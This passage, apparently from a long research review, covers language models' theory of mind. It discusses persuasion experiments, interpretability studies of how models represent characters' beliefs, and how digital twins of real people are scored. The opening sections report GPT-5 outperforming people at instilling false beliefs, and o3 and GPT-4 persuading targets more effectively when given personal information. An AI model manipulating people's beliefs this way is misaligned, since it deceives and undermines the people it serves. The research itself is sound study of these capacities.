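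In Slater and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5 was much better than people at producing false beliefs. But those tasks resemble the revealed condition, because the model has controlled everything Olivia has seen and doesn't have to ask her what she knows. GPT-5's success therefore doesn't show whether it would also do better than o3 at discovering what someone thinks.

### Whether facts about a person help to persuade them

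Comparing the hidden and revealed conditions also shows whether a persuader does better when it knows more about the target. Human persuaders did not do significantly better in any of the three experiments. OpenAI's o3 was far more successful at persuading the bot when it had the extra information. With people who had assigned values, its success rate rose from 51% to 66%, but this could easily have been chance. With people using their own values, it rose from 43% to 94%.

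That last increase rests on very few games. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not match the values they had assigned or estimated. In the revealed condition of the third experiment, this left 18 of o3's 83 completed games, and o3 won 17 of them. When they relaxed the exclusions, o3 no longer did significantly better with the information than without it, but it still did significantly better than human persuaders who had the same information.

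Larger experiments have tested more ordinary personal facts, with mixed results. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated online with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, sex, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with its side were 81% higher (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) than when they debated a person who did not have them. When GPT-4 also lacked the facts, it had no significant advantage over such a person. This hints that the facts helped, but it is not a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without them.

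Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues made that kind of comparison on a much larger scale in experiments also published in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Personalising the conversation changed people's views by less than one additional percentage point on average. Training a model further to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27%. These increases are relative, so a 51% gain would raise a ten-point shift in opinion to about 15 points. Personalisation helped far less, so a system without personal facts about its users could still influence them.

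Differences in the kind of information available may partly explain why o3 gained so much with the bot while personalisation added so little in the largest study. In the revealed condition, o3 had exact information about the bot's missing facts and its preferences, and nothing else could change the bot's choice. Age and party are only a rough guide to what someone values and little guide to what they already know about a policy. A general argument can also convince real people even if it isn't tailored to them.

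## Evidence from inside the network

A model that gives the right answer about Sally may have tracked what she saw, or it may have followed a rule that happens to work. When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the numbers it computes while answering. Several teams have done this to test whether models represent a character's belief separately from the facts, and whether they use that representation to answer.

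### Reading information out and changing it

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers called activations. The model updates these lists in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. By the last layer, the activations at the final token must contain all the information used to choose the next token.

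The simplest way to look for a belief in these numbers is probing. Researchers run many stories through the model, record its activations, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a fact about each story, such as whether Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. A common kind of probe calculates a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it can't do much computation of its own. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain information about Sally's belief.

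The model may not use the information that researchers can read from its activations. Researchers therefore also change some of the activations while the model is running and check whether its answer changes. If one specific change alters the answer in the way they predicted, and random changes don't, that part of the activations probably affects the answer.

### Decoding and steering a character's belief

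*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. In one of the stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor would believe it.

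Using the best head, the probe predicted the truth with about 98% accuracy and Noor's belief with about 78%, where guessing would score 50%. For most heads, its accuracy on her belief was no better than chance. A probe that detected only the words "does not see" would also score at chance, because the right answer depends on both what Noor saw and what the statement says. Some heads must therefore have held information that combined the two.

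Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of 16 heads in various directions while Mistral answered questions about what characters believed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, a story counts as correct only if the model got both versions right.

| Direction of the shift | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
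| "The character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| "This is not true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| "The character believes this, and it is not true" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The third row shows why probing is weaker evidence. The probe could decode the character's belief from the activations, but pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality outweighed the change. Pushing in the combined direction, shown in the last row, doubled the score on false beliefs.

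The steering may have corrected a bias more than it improved Mistral's understanding. A model that represents what Noor saw but too often answers according to what is actually true would improve if steered the other way. In DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of shift raised the false-belief score from 47% to 74% but lowered the true-belief score from 73% to 63%, so the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Some of Mistral's gain was also only a matter of format, since in at least three of the 33 false-belief stories it newly got right, its original answer had described the belief correctly but given the wrong letter.

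The combined direction also helped with types of question that were not used to find it. The researchers found it using questions about beliefs, and when they applied it to questions about what the character would do, Mistral's false-belief score rose from 30% to 40%. Mistral's score on ToMi, which uses quite different stories, rose from 64% to 71%, while its scores on a general knowledge exam stayed the same. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues later found that belief representations are better and more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

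Models can hold useful information about an opponent and leave it largely unused. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B and two smaller open models play repeated games against an opponent with fixed habits. Probes of the models' activations estimated those habits more accurately than the models did when asked. Choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have raised the models' expected winnings in about 95% of games. Shifting the activations towards a different estimate moved the models' play in the expected direction only about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probes may have captured little more than a tally of past moves, since a similar classifier working directly from the game record did almost as well. Even if so, the models made poor use of that tally, much as Llama 2 did in rock-paper-scissors.

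### What disturbing a few parameters harms

Researchers can also intervene on a model's parameters, which stay the same whatever text it reads. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated which parameters most affected a model's answers to false-belief stories and their true-belief controls. From this set, they excluded the parameters that mattered most for predicting ordinary text, then replaced each of the rest with an average value. They tested the altered models on Kosinski's tasks.

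Changing around 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, lowered the scores of most models. Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 67% to 43%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 62% to 49%. Changing the same number of parameters at random had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues tried a range of amounts for each model and reported the one that lowered scores the most, so these drops are worst cases.

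Besides doing worse on theory-of-mind tests, the altered models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most scored lower on the general knowledge exam. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to the way these models encode the position of each word. After the change, attention heads began to draw on the wrong tokens. For example, one head that had attended to words like "the" and "of" attended to commas instead. The researchers found no set of parameters with this effect in Jamba, which encodes position differently.

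A model that loses track of where words are will struggle to work out who moved what, just as people without their glasses may do badly at reading emotions in faces even though they still understand emotions. The errors also don't look like the loss of a specific ability to attribute false beliefs. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B improved from 88% to 96% on false-belief stories about misleading labels, but fell from 41% to 17% on the control in which the character can see into an open container.

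Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report a more selective effect. They built an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models, and used it to study Pythia-1B, which has only 1 billion parameters. The prompts described someone with a mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics cure malaria, and asked either what the person believed or what was true. Switching off one attention head lowered accuracy on the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts fell only from 78% to 71%. Switching off a few other heads lowered accuracy on the facts to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%.

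But the prompt states what the person believes, so a head that copied the stated answer would produce the same result. The order in which the two abilities developed also fits this explanation. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia could report the stated belief well, but its ability to keep the fact apart from the belief developed slowly over the remaining 141,000.

### How a model connects a character, an object and a drink

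Finding a head or a direction that matters doesn't explain how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains this for simple stories about two people. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but the right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown".

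The main process is called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a marker. One stays next to a piece of information in the story, and the other goes to a later token, where the model needs that information. An attention head then matches the copies and retrieves the information.

Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama 3 70B, the model that Prakash and colleagues studied most closely, the steps are:

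1. The model marks each person, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob is the first person, the bottle is the first container, and beer is the first drink (layers 20 to 34 of 80).
2. It copies Bob's marker and the bottle's marker to the word "beer", where they join beer's own marker. This binds the three together. Carla, the cup and coffee form a second group (layers 33 to 38).
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model copies their markers to the final token. Attention heads match them with the pair stored at "beer" and bring back the marker for "first drink" (by about layer 34).
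4. The model uses the marker for "first drink" to find the word "beer" and gives it as the answer (layers 52 to 56).

The researchers tested each step by copying activations from one story into another. In the original story, the right answer about Carla's cup is coffee, the second drink. In the donor story, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea. Copying the final token's activations from the donor story after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the token already held the answer as a word. Between layers 34 and 52, copying them changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activations evidently meant "first drink", which was beer in the original story.

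This odd result is hard to explain as a surface shortcut, because neither a memorised link between cups and coffee nor a stored answer would produce "beer". Prakash and colleagues predicted it from the steps above before they looked for it in the model.

### How visibility changes what the model retrieves

In other versions of the story, Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's, so Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the model uses another lookback here. It creates a marker for the sentence about who can see whom, with one copy at that sentence and another at the question. When the copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla that lets it answer for Bob as well.

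To test this, the researchers copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen. Copying only the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, before the model had split the marker into two copies. Copying only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31, once the model had retrieved the information. In the layers between, neither worked alone but copying both did, as one would expect if the two copies of the marker had to match.

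The researchers could not establish exactly what the model retrieves in this step. It may be the marker for Carla, but they can't determine this from stories with only two people.

The prompt also included the rule that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and an instruction to answer "unknown" otherwise. The experiments therefore show how the model applies this rule, but not that it would have supplied the rule itself. Each test used 80 cases drawn from stories the model could answer correctly, so the results provide little evidence about how it makes mistakes.

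Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 405B used the same steps, so the mechanism is not limited to small models. In a preliminary check on the more varied BigToM stories, Llama 3 70B also seemed to use lookbacks, but the markers occupied different parts of its activations, and Prakash and colleagues could not say why. The model may use the same method in different kinds of story without a single, shared representation of belief.

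### A blue cup that is really red

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how a model keeps a belief apart from the truth when the text gives both. They gave the model sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had it complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

They found two parts, both small portions of the activations rather than separate pieces of the network. The part they call the value slot holds a colour. The router is active when the model reads the question, and it determines whether the model answers with Anna's colour or the real one.

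In the basic swap experiment, the researchers tested what the slot does by giving the model two sentences, one in which Anna believes the cup is blue and one in which she believes it is red. They used a search method to find a small slice of the activations that controlled the answer, then copied that slice from the red example to the blue one and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from "blue" to "red".

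If the slot belonged to Anna's belief, a slice found using belief questions should have little effect on questions about reality. The researchers measured this as:

transfer = (effect on reality − effect of a random slice) ÷ (effect on belief − effect of a random slice)

For example, if the slice changed 93% of belief answers and 84% of reality answers, and a random slice changed 3% of each, subtracting the 3% would give a transfer of 81 ÷ 90, or 90%. Steele and colleagues found a transfer of 89% to 95% from belief to reality across Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo 2. Transfer from reality to belief was similar, though only 85% in OLMo 2. The slot therefore controls the colour in the answer, whether the question is about Anna's belief or about the cup itself.

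Probing alone would have been misleading here. In one of the Qwen models, a probe at the colour word distinguished with 100% accuracy between colours from the sentence about Anna and colours from the one about reality, but the slice that controlled the colour did not use this information to separate the two.

To find the router, the researchers took activations from a question about someone's belief about another object of a different colour, such as a green hat, and copied a small slice of them into the question about the cup. A model that would otherwise have said "red" now said "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. It did not say "green", which suggests that the slice did not carry a colour. This happened in every case, and a matching slice from a question about reality switched answers from belief to reality just as reliably. Each router had little effect when the researchers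 used it to do what the other did.

A search for a slice that changes answers can find one that the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed the routers during ordinary runs. In OLMo 2, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random slice made almost no difference.

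The slot also worked for beliefs the model had to infer from what a character had seen, such as when Anna sees Ben paint the cup blue but doesn't see someone repaint it red. A slice found using stated beliefs had most of its usual effect on inferred ones, and vice versa. Changing which painter the character saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about visibility rarely changed a stated belief.

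### Recency, copying and the size of the model

A model could answer some of these questions by naming the last colour in the text. Steele and colleagues randomised the sentence order and compared accuracy in the two orders. A large difference meant the model was relying on recency.

The model could also copy the only colour in a story, so the researchers put two in each. On questions about nested beliefs, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. A router found using "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it was not just detecting one word.

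To test the effect of model size, they used a slightly different story. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. All three models with about 3 billion parameters either did badly or gave answers that depended on the order of the painting. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on who painted last. Pythia-2.8B relied entirely on which color came last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, as did GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5, though the researchers could not examine the internals of those two.

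This fits the rise in behavioural scores with model size, but part of the change came from how the researchers asked the questions. After seeing four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B answered the question about Carol equally well in both orders. Examples did not help it distinguish a stated belief from a stated fact. They raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to about 95% on that task, but taught the 3-billion-parameter model a strategy that depended on sentence order. The smaller model therefore seems to have had some ability to work out what Carol saw, but not to keep track of two conflicting descriptions of the cup.

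The internal experiments covered only models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and used very simple sentences. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was accurate enough on both kinds of question in only one of five samples of sentences, although the transfer between belief and reality was stable in all five. The 14-billion-parameter model passed every time. The stories say outright who can see what, so unlike Ullman's altered stories, they don't test whether a model would realise that Sam can see into a transparent bag.

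### Paintings, motives and real people

The same mechanism also handles things unrelated to minds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found a shared slot and router for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. For example, a flower may be red in reality and purple in a portrait, and the model has to keep the two apart in much the same way as it separates Anna's cup from the real one.

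The mechanism still does much of what the Sally-Anne test requires, which is to keep a second version of the world apart from the real one. A system that does this reliably is doing more than repeating a familiar ending. But a portrait has no desires and makes no decisions. In the stories about cups, Anna has no reason to prefer either colour, and her belief leads to no action. Steele and colleagues say they did not test whether a model can predict actions from beliefs, which a causal model of minds would have to do.

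Some researchers have begun to look for desires and intentions as well. *CoSToM* (2026) takes activations from one copy of a model as it processes a conversation, inserts them into a second copy, and prompts that copy to state what a speaker believes, wants or intends. This method is more flexible than a simple probe, but the second copy is a full language model and may itself infer the speaker's motive from what the activations contain about the conversation. A correct answer would therefore not show that the first copy had already inferred it.

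None of these experiments tested for knowledge of a real person. The lookbacks in Prakash and colleagues' study work for any two names because the model marks characters by their order in the story.

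## How predictions of a particular person are scored

The story determines what Sally believes, so anyone can work out the right answer. When a model predicts a real person's answer, the right answer is whatever that person said, and they might say something different next month.

Most of the systems in these tests are digital twins, language models that receive data about one real person and answer as that person would. Researchers score the twins' predictions in several ways, and the same predictions can look good on one measure and useless on another.

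### Accuracy, correlation and spread

The simplest measure is how often the prediction and the person's answer are the same:

exact-match accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

This suits questions without a natural order, such as which party someone voted for. On a numerical scale, it treats a guess that is one point off like a guess that is six points off. To give credit for near misses, researchers use the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between prediction and answer:

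accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and whose twin answers 6. The error is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

Between-person correlation measures how well the predictions for one question track who answers higher and who answers lower:

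r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) ÷ √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Here pᵢ is the prediction for person i, aᵢ is that person's answer, and p̄ and ā are the averages across people.

The last basic measure compares how widely the two sets of answers vary:

spread ratio = standard deviation of the predictions ÷ standard deviation of the real answers

A ratio below 1 means that the simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, which is called under-dispersion.

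Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The table compares four ways of predicting their answers.

| Method | Predictions | Exact matches | Accuracy | Correlation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20% | 0.88 | None | 0 |
| True answer plus 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0% | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answers, wrong people | 4, 7, 5, 3, 6 | 20% | 0.84 | 0 | 1 |
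| Halfway between 5 and the true answer | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 20% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.5 |

Always guessing 5 gives errors of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. They average 1.2, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.12, or 0.88, even though the guesses don't distinguish between the five people. The correlation is undefined because the predictions never vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. Guessing 2 too high for everyone lowers the accuracy to 0.80 but puts the five people in the right order. A researcher with a few real answers could spot the constant error and subtract it.

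The third method has the right average and spread but no information about who gave which answer. Likewise, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling a model's predictions among the people in each group of an experiment leaves the average effect unchanged. They found a real case close to this in a test of framing, which measures how the wording of a choice affects people's answers. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their GPT-4.1-mini twins, but after the researchers removed each group's average, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003.

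### Correlation across questions

Some researchers calculate the correlation between a model's predictions and one person's actual answers across many questions. This correlation can be high even if the model has no information about the person.

Suppose two people rate how much they enjoy seeing friends, cooking and filling in tax forms. One answers 9, 5 and 1, and the other answers 7, 5 and 3. A model predicts the average answers, 8, 5 and 2, for both people. For each person, the correlation between predicted and actual answers across the three questions is a perfect 1. But the predictions don't show which person enjoys seeing friends more, because they are the same for both. The model scores well only because most people enjoy seeing friends more than filling in tax forms.

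In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) predicted each person's answer to a question using the average answer of everyone else. Across 1,567 people, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.415 with the person's own answers. Digital twins based on GPT-4.1 averaged 0.350, although they had each person's full survey record.

Peng and colleagues note that they calculated correlations across people, whereas *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) first reported a much higher figure calculated across questions. The two figures are therefore not comparable.

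Ahn and colleagues remove the problem by subtracting each question's average from both the answers and the predictions. They then square the correlation between the remainders, which gives the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. This share was between 1.8% and 10.8% in four datasets, with models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1. In one dataset, where GPT-4.1 scored 4.44%, they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did no better. When they reassigned the GPT-4.1 predictions to other people at random, the score never rose above 0.036%, so the twins' predictions contained a little information about the individuals.

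### Allowing for people who change their answers

People often give a different answer when someone asks them the same question again. Test-retest agreement is how often they give the same one, and many researchers divide by it:

normalised accuracy = accuracy ÷ test-retest agreement

The idea is that a model should not lose marks for failing to predict changes that the person could not have predicted either. But the result can be flattering. If a model is right 70% of the time and people agree with themselves 80% of the time, its normalised accuracy is 0.875. Suppose that always choosing the most common answer would have been right 60% of the time. That method has a normalised accuracy of 0.75 without using any information about the person. A more informative measure is how much of the distance between the baseline and the retest the model has covered:

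gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (test-retest agreement − baseline)

Here it is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), so the model has closed only half the gap.

Ahn and colleagues rescored digital twins from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 Americans who answered more than 500 questions and repeated some of them about four weeks later. The twins reached 89.0% of test-retest accuracy, but predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%, so the twins closed none of the gap between that baseline and test-retest accuracy.

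Test-retest agreement is not a strict ceiling, either. Suppose a woman answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2 each time, regardless of what she said before. She gives the same answer twice with probability:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model that always guesses "yes" is right 80% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of about 1.18. The score is above 1 because her first answer is sometimes the unlikely one, which makes it a worse predictor of her second answer than a constant "yes". It therefore does not mean the model has more information about her than she has about herself.

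A model's correlation with people's answers can exceed the retest correlation for the same reason. After Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average, the correlation between people's first and second answers in Twin-2K-500 was 0.612. They take this to mean that 61.2% of the variation between people is stable and the rest is noise. A model that predicted the stable part perfectly would have a correlation of √0.612, or about 0.78, with either set of answers. The twins' squared correlation was 5.28%, about 9% of the 61.2% that was possible, so people's inconsistency explains little of the twins' low score.

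Park and colleagues also adjust some correlations for noise in both the people's answers and the model's:

corrected correlation = r ÷ √(reliability of people × reliability of model)

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, a correlation of 0.30 rises to 0.41 after correction. The corrected figure estimates how well the stable parts of the two sets of answers match, but it overstates how well the model would predict an actual answer.

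Normalised accuracy also depends on the time between the two surveys. Park and colleagues waited two weeks, half as long as the typical gap in Twin-2K-500. A longer wait gives people more time to change their minds or forget what they said, which would lower test-retest agreement and raise the model's normalised accuracy even if its predictions were no better.

### Which baselines to compare with

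Random answers are the lowest baseline, but they can score well when accuracy depends on how close a guess is to the person's actual answer, because even bad guesses earn partial credit. In Peng and colleagues' study, random answers scored 0.629 on average.

Always giving the most common answer is a much harder baseline to beat. On Park and colleagues' questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, it was right 59.3% of the time, compared with 35% for random guessing. One objection is that this comparison is unfair to a twin, which is not usually given other people's answers. Taking the most common answers from an earlier survey partly meets this objection. Park and colleagues did this with the public 2022 results and got 56.3% on the 132 questions they could compare.

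Researchers should also ask the same language model the same questions without any personal data, which shows what it assumes about people in general. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 members of a Dutch survey panel. Without any information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of a typical person's answers. This rose to 50.7% with 34 background facts, such as age and income, and to 53.1% when the model also had a profile and relevant past answers. Most of the final score therefore required no information about the person.

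The version with background facts is a demographic baseline, which shows how well a model can predict a person from group knowledge alone. A twin given that person's interview or past answers has to beat this baseline before anyone can credit the extra data with improving the prediction.

Average scores can also hide failures with unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had GPT-4 and three open models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire for them. Predictions based on the posts were not consistently better than the models' default answers. The models often stayed near the middle of the scale, which works well for people with middling scores but badly for very outgoing or very anxious people. The researchers therefore reported errors separately for people with low, intermediate and high scores.

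A conventional statistical model can show whether the personal data contained useful information that the twin did not use. Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of facts about the person and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. In Twin-2K-500, it accounted for 15.35% of the differences between people, about three times as much as the twins did from the same records. The comparison favored the regression, because it had also learned from other participants' answers to the question, which the twins did not have. Still, the result shows that the records contained more information about these differences than the twins used.

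### How well people predict those they know

A more familiar comparison is how well friends and relatives predict a person's choices. Medical researchers have studied this because someone often has to choose treatment for a patient who can no longer decide. They ask patients what they would want in an imagined situation, then ask the people who would decide for them to guess the answer. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, one review combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of people. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the guesses were right 68% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time when the situation involved dementia.

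These percentages need baselines too. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, 200 patients chose between a drug and no treatment. Their relatives or other representatives guessed correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so saying "drug" every time would have done slightly better. The study therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses the same statistic to test whether simulated people answer consistently:

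kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The representatives also chose the drug for 97.5% of patients, so chance agreement was 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Observed agreement was 0.96, which gives a kappa of about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across the study's four scenarios, the guesses were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18.

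Couples are not much better at predicting everyday tastes. In *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010), 58 couples rated 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale and predicted their partner's ratings. The study used uncommon items so that people could not simply remember what their partner liked.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| The judge's own rating | 34.5% |
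| Most popular rating among all participants | 39.9% |
| The judge's prediction | 40.2% |
| The partner's own rating six to eight weeks later | 53.1% |

The couples' predictions had a normalised accuracy of 0.76 but closed only about 2% of the gap between the most popular rating and the retest. The couples did not know the most popular ratings, so they may have used knowledge of their partners to make up for knowing less about everyone else. They expected to be right 61.7% of the time, which is more often than their partners repeated their own ratings on the retest.

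Couples together for about 41 years did worse than those together for about two (36.5% against 42.2%). The older couples more often wrongly assumed that their partner shared their tastes. *Honesty and openness are the primary personality traits that long-term couples share* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar tendency in a newer study, although the spouses in that study judged each other's personalities accurately overall.

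Earlier studies of more familiar topics found higher correlations. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.51 for spouses predicting each other's attitudes, interests and purchases. For predictions of preferences for activities such as board games, they cite 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for college roommates. The correlation was only 0.27 when spouses predicted each other's preferences for new product ideas. To compare a digital twin with these figures, researchers would need to use similar questions and calculate the correlation the same way.

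In a study described in the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, widely available models predicted people's personality, key behaviours and daily emotions at least as accurately as those closest to them did. But knowing someone's personality may not help much with a specific question. In Twin-2K-500, about nine-tenths of the stable differences between people were specific to particular questions, and the rest came from some people giving generally higher answers than others. Ahn and colleagues note that a person may like jazz and dislike cilantro more than most people do, and that a general description is unlikely to mention either.

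## Simulations of real people from interviews and surveys

Two American research teams have each built digital twins of more than a thousand people, using hours of interviews or survey questions per person. Their results seem to contradict each other. In 2024, Park and colleagues, at Stanford University and elsewhere, reported that their twins reached 85% normalised accuracy on a major social survey. Peng and colleagues, at Columbia University, later found that their own twins were barely more accurate than a language model with no information about the person.

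### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park and colleagues recruited adults across the United States in the summer of 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each person talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It asked 99 questions from an existing interview study, the American Voices Project, and added about 82 follow-up questions. It first asked for the person's life story and later covered topics such as race and experiences of arrest. The researchers used another team's questions so that they could not tailor the interview to the tests that followed.

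Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, 1,052 of them repeated everything except the interview.

The 2024 twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had it write four sets of notes on each transcript, one each as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. To predict an answer, they gave it the transcript and the notes from the most relevant role, and told it to consider what kind of person would choose each option.

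In a version of the study from November 2026, they rebuilt the twins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped the expert notes. They also compared five kinds of personal information:

- demographics (age, sex, race, party and political ideology)
- a short paragraph the person had written about themselves
- the person's answers to other survey questions
- the interview
- the interview and the survey answers together

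The prompt never included the person's answer to the question the model had to predict. The researchers also removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
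| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with the interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview twins' normalised accuracy is 69.4 ÷ 79.5, or about 87%, close to the 2024 headline figure. But on the same measure, the twins with demographics reach 76%, and always choosing the most common answer reaches 75%. The headline figure is therefore high largely because the survey answers are predictable.

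The twins with both interview and survey answers closed 65% of the gap between the demographic baseline and the retest:

(72.8 − 60.4) ÷ (79.5 − 60.4) = 12.4 ÷ 19.1 = 65%

The interview alone closed 47% of the gap. This is much stronger evidence that the twins used what people had said about themselves than the 2024 headline result was.

Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions, closed 77% of the gap. Without fine-tuning, it scored 69.0%. When fine-tuned but given only demographic information, it scored 62.2%, so it needed the personal data to do well.

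A conventional method that combines many small decision trees scored 72.6% from demographics and survey answers, almost exactly the same as the best Claude twins. However, it had to be trained on about 840 other people's answers to each question. With only 200, it scored 69.8%. The Claude twins needed no one else's answers, so a researcher could use them for a question no one had answered yet.

### Where the improvement came from

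The personal data helped more with some subjects than others. The last column of this table shows how much of the gap between the demographics and retest results the twins closed using both interview and survey answers.

| Kind of question | Demographics | Interview and survey | Retest | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes (67 questions) | 62% | 71% | 78% | 56% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 69% | 79% | 44% |
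| Self-descriptions, such as health and social class (18) | 45% | 68% | 76% | 74% |
| Facts and behaviour (35) | 65% | 81% | 85% | 80% |

Self-descriptions and facts make up about a third of the questions but account for about half of the overall improvement. Many of these answers come up when people talk about their lives. Park and colleagues found that the interview directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if someone says they are a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work.

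This takes general knowledge and careful reading, but it is different from predicting an opinion the person has never expressed. The interview twins did better than the survey twins on facts, while the survey twins did better on attitudes, probably because they had the person's answers on related issues.

When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Twins given bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7%, so what people said mattered much more than how they said it. A conventional classifier given a numerical representation of each transcript scored only 61.6%, about the same as it scored from demographics alone.

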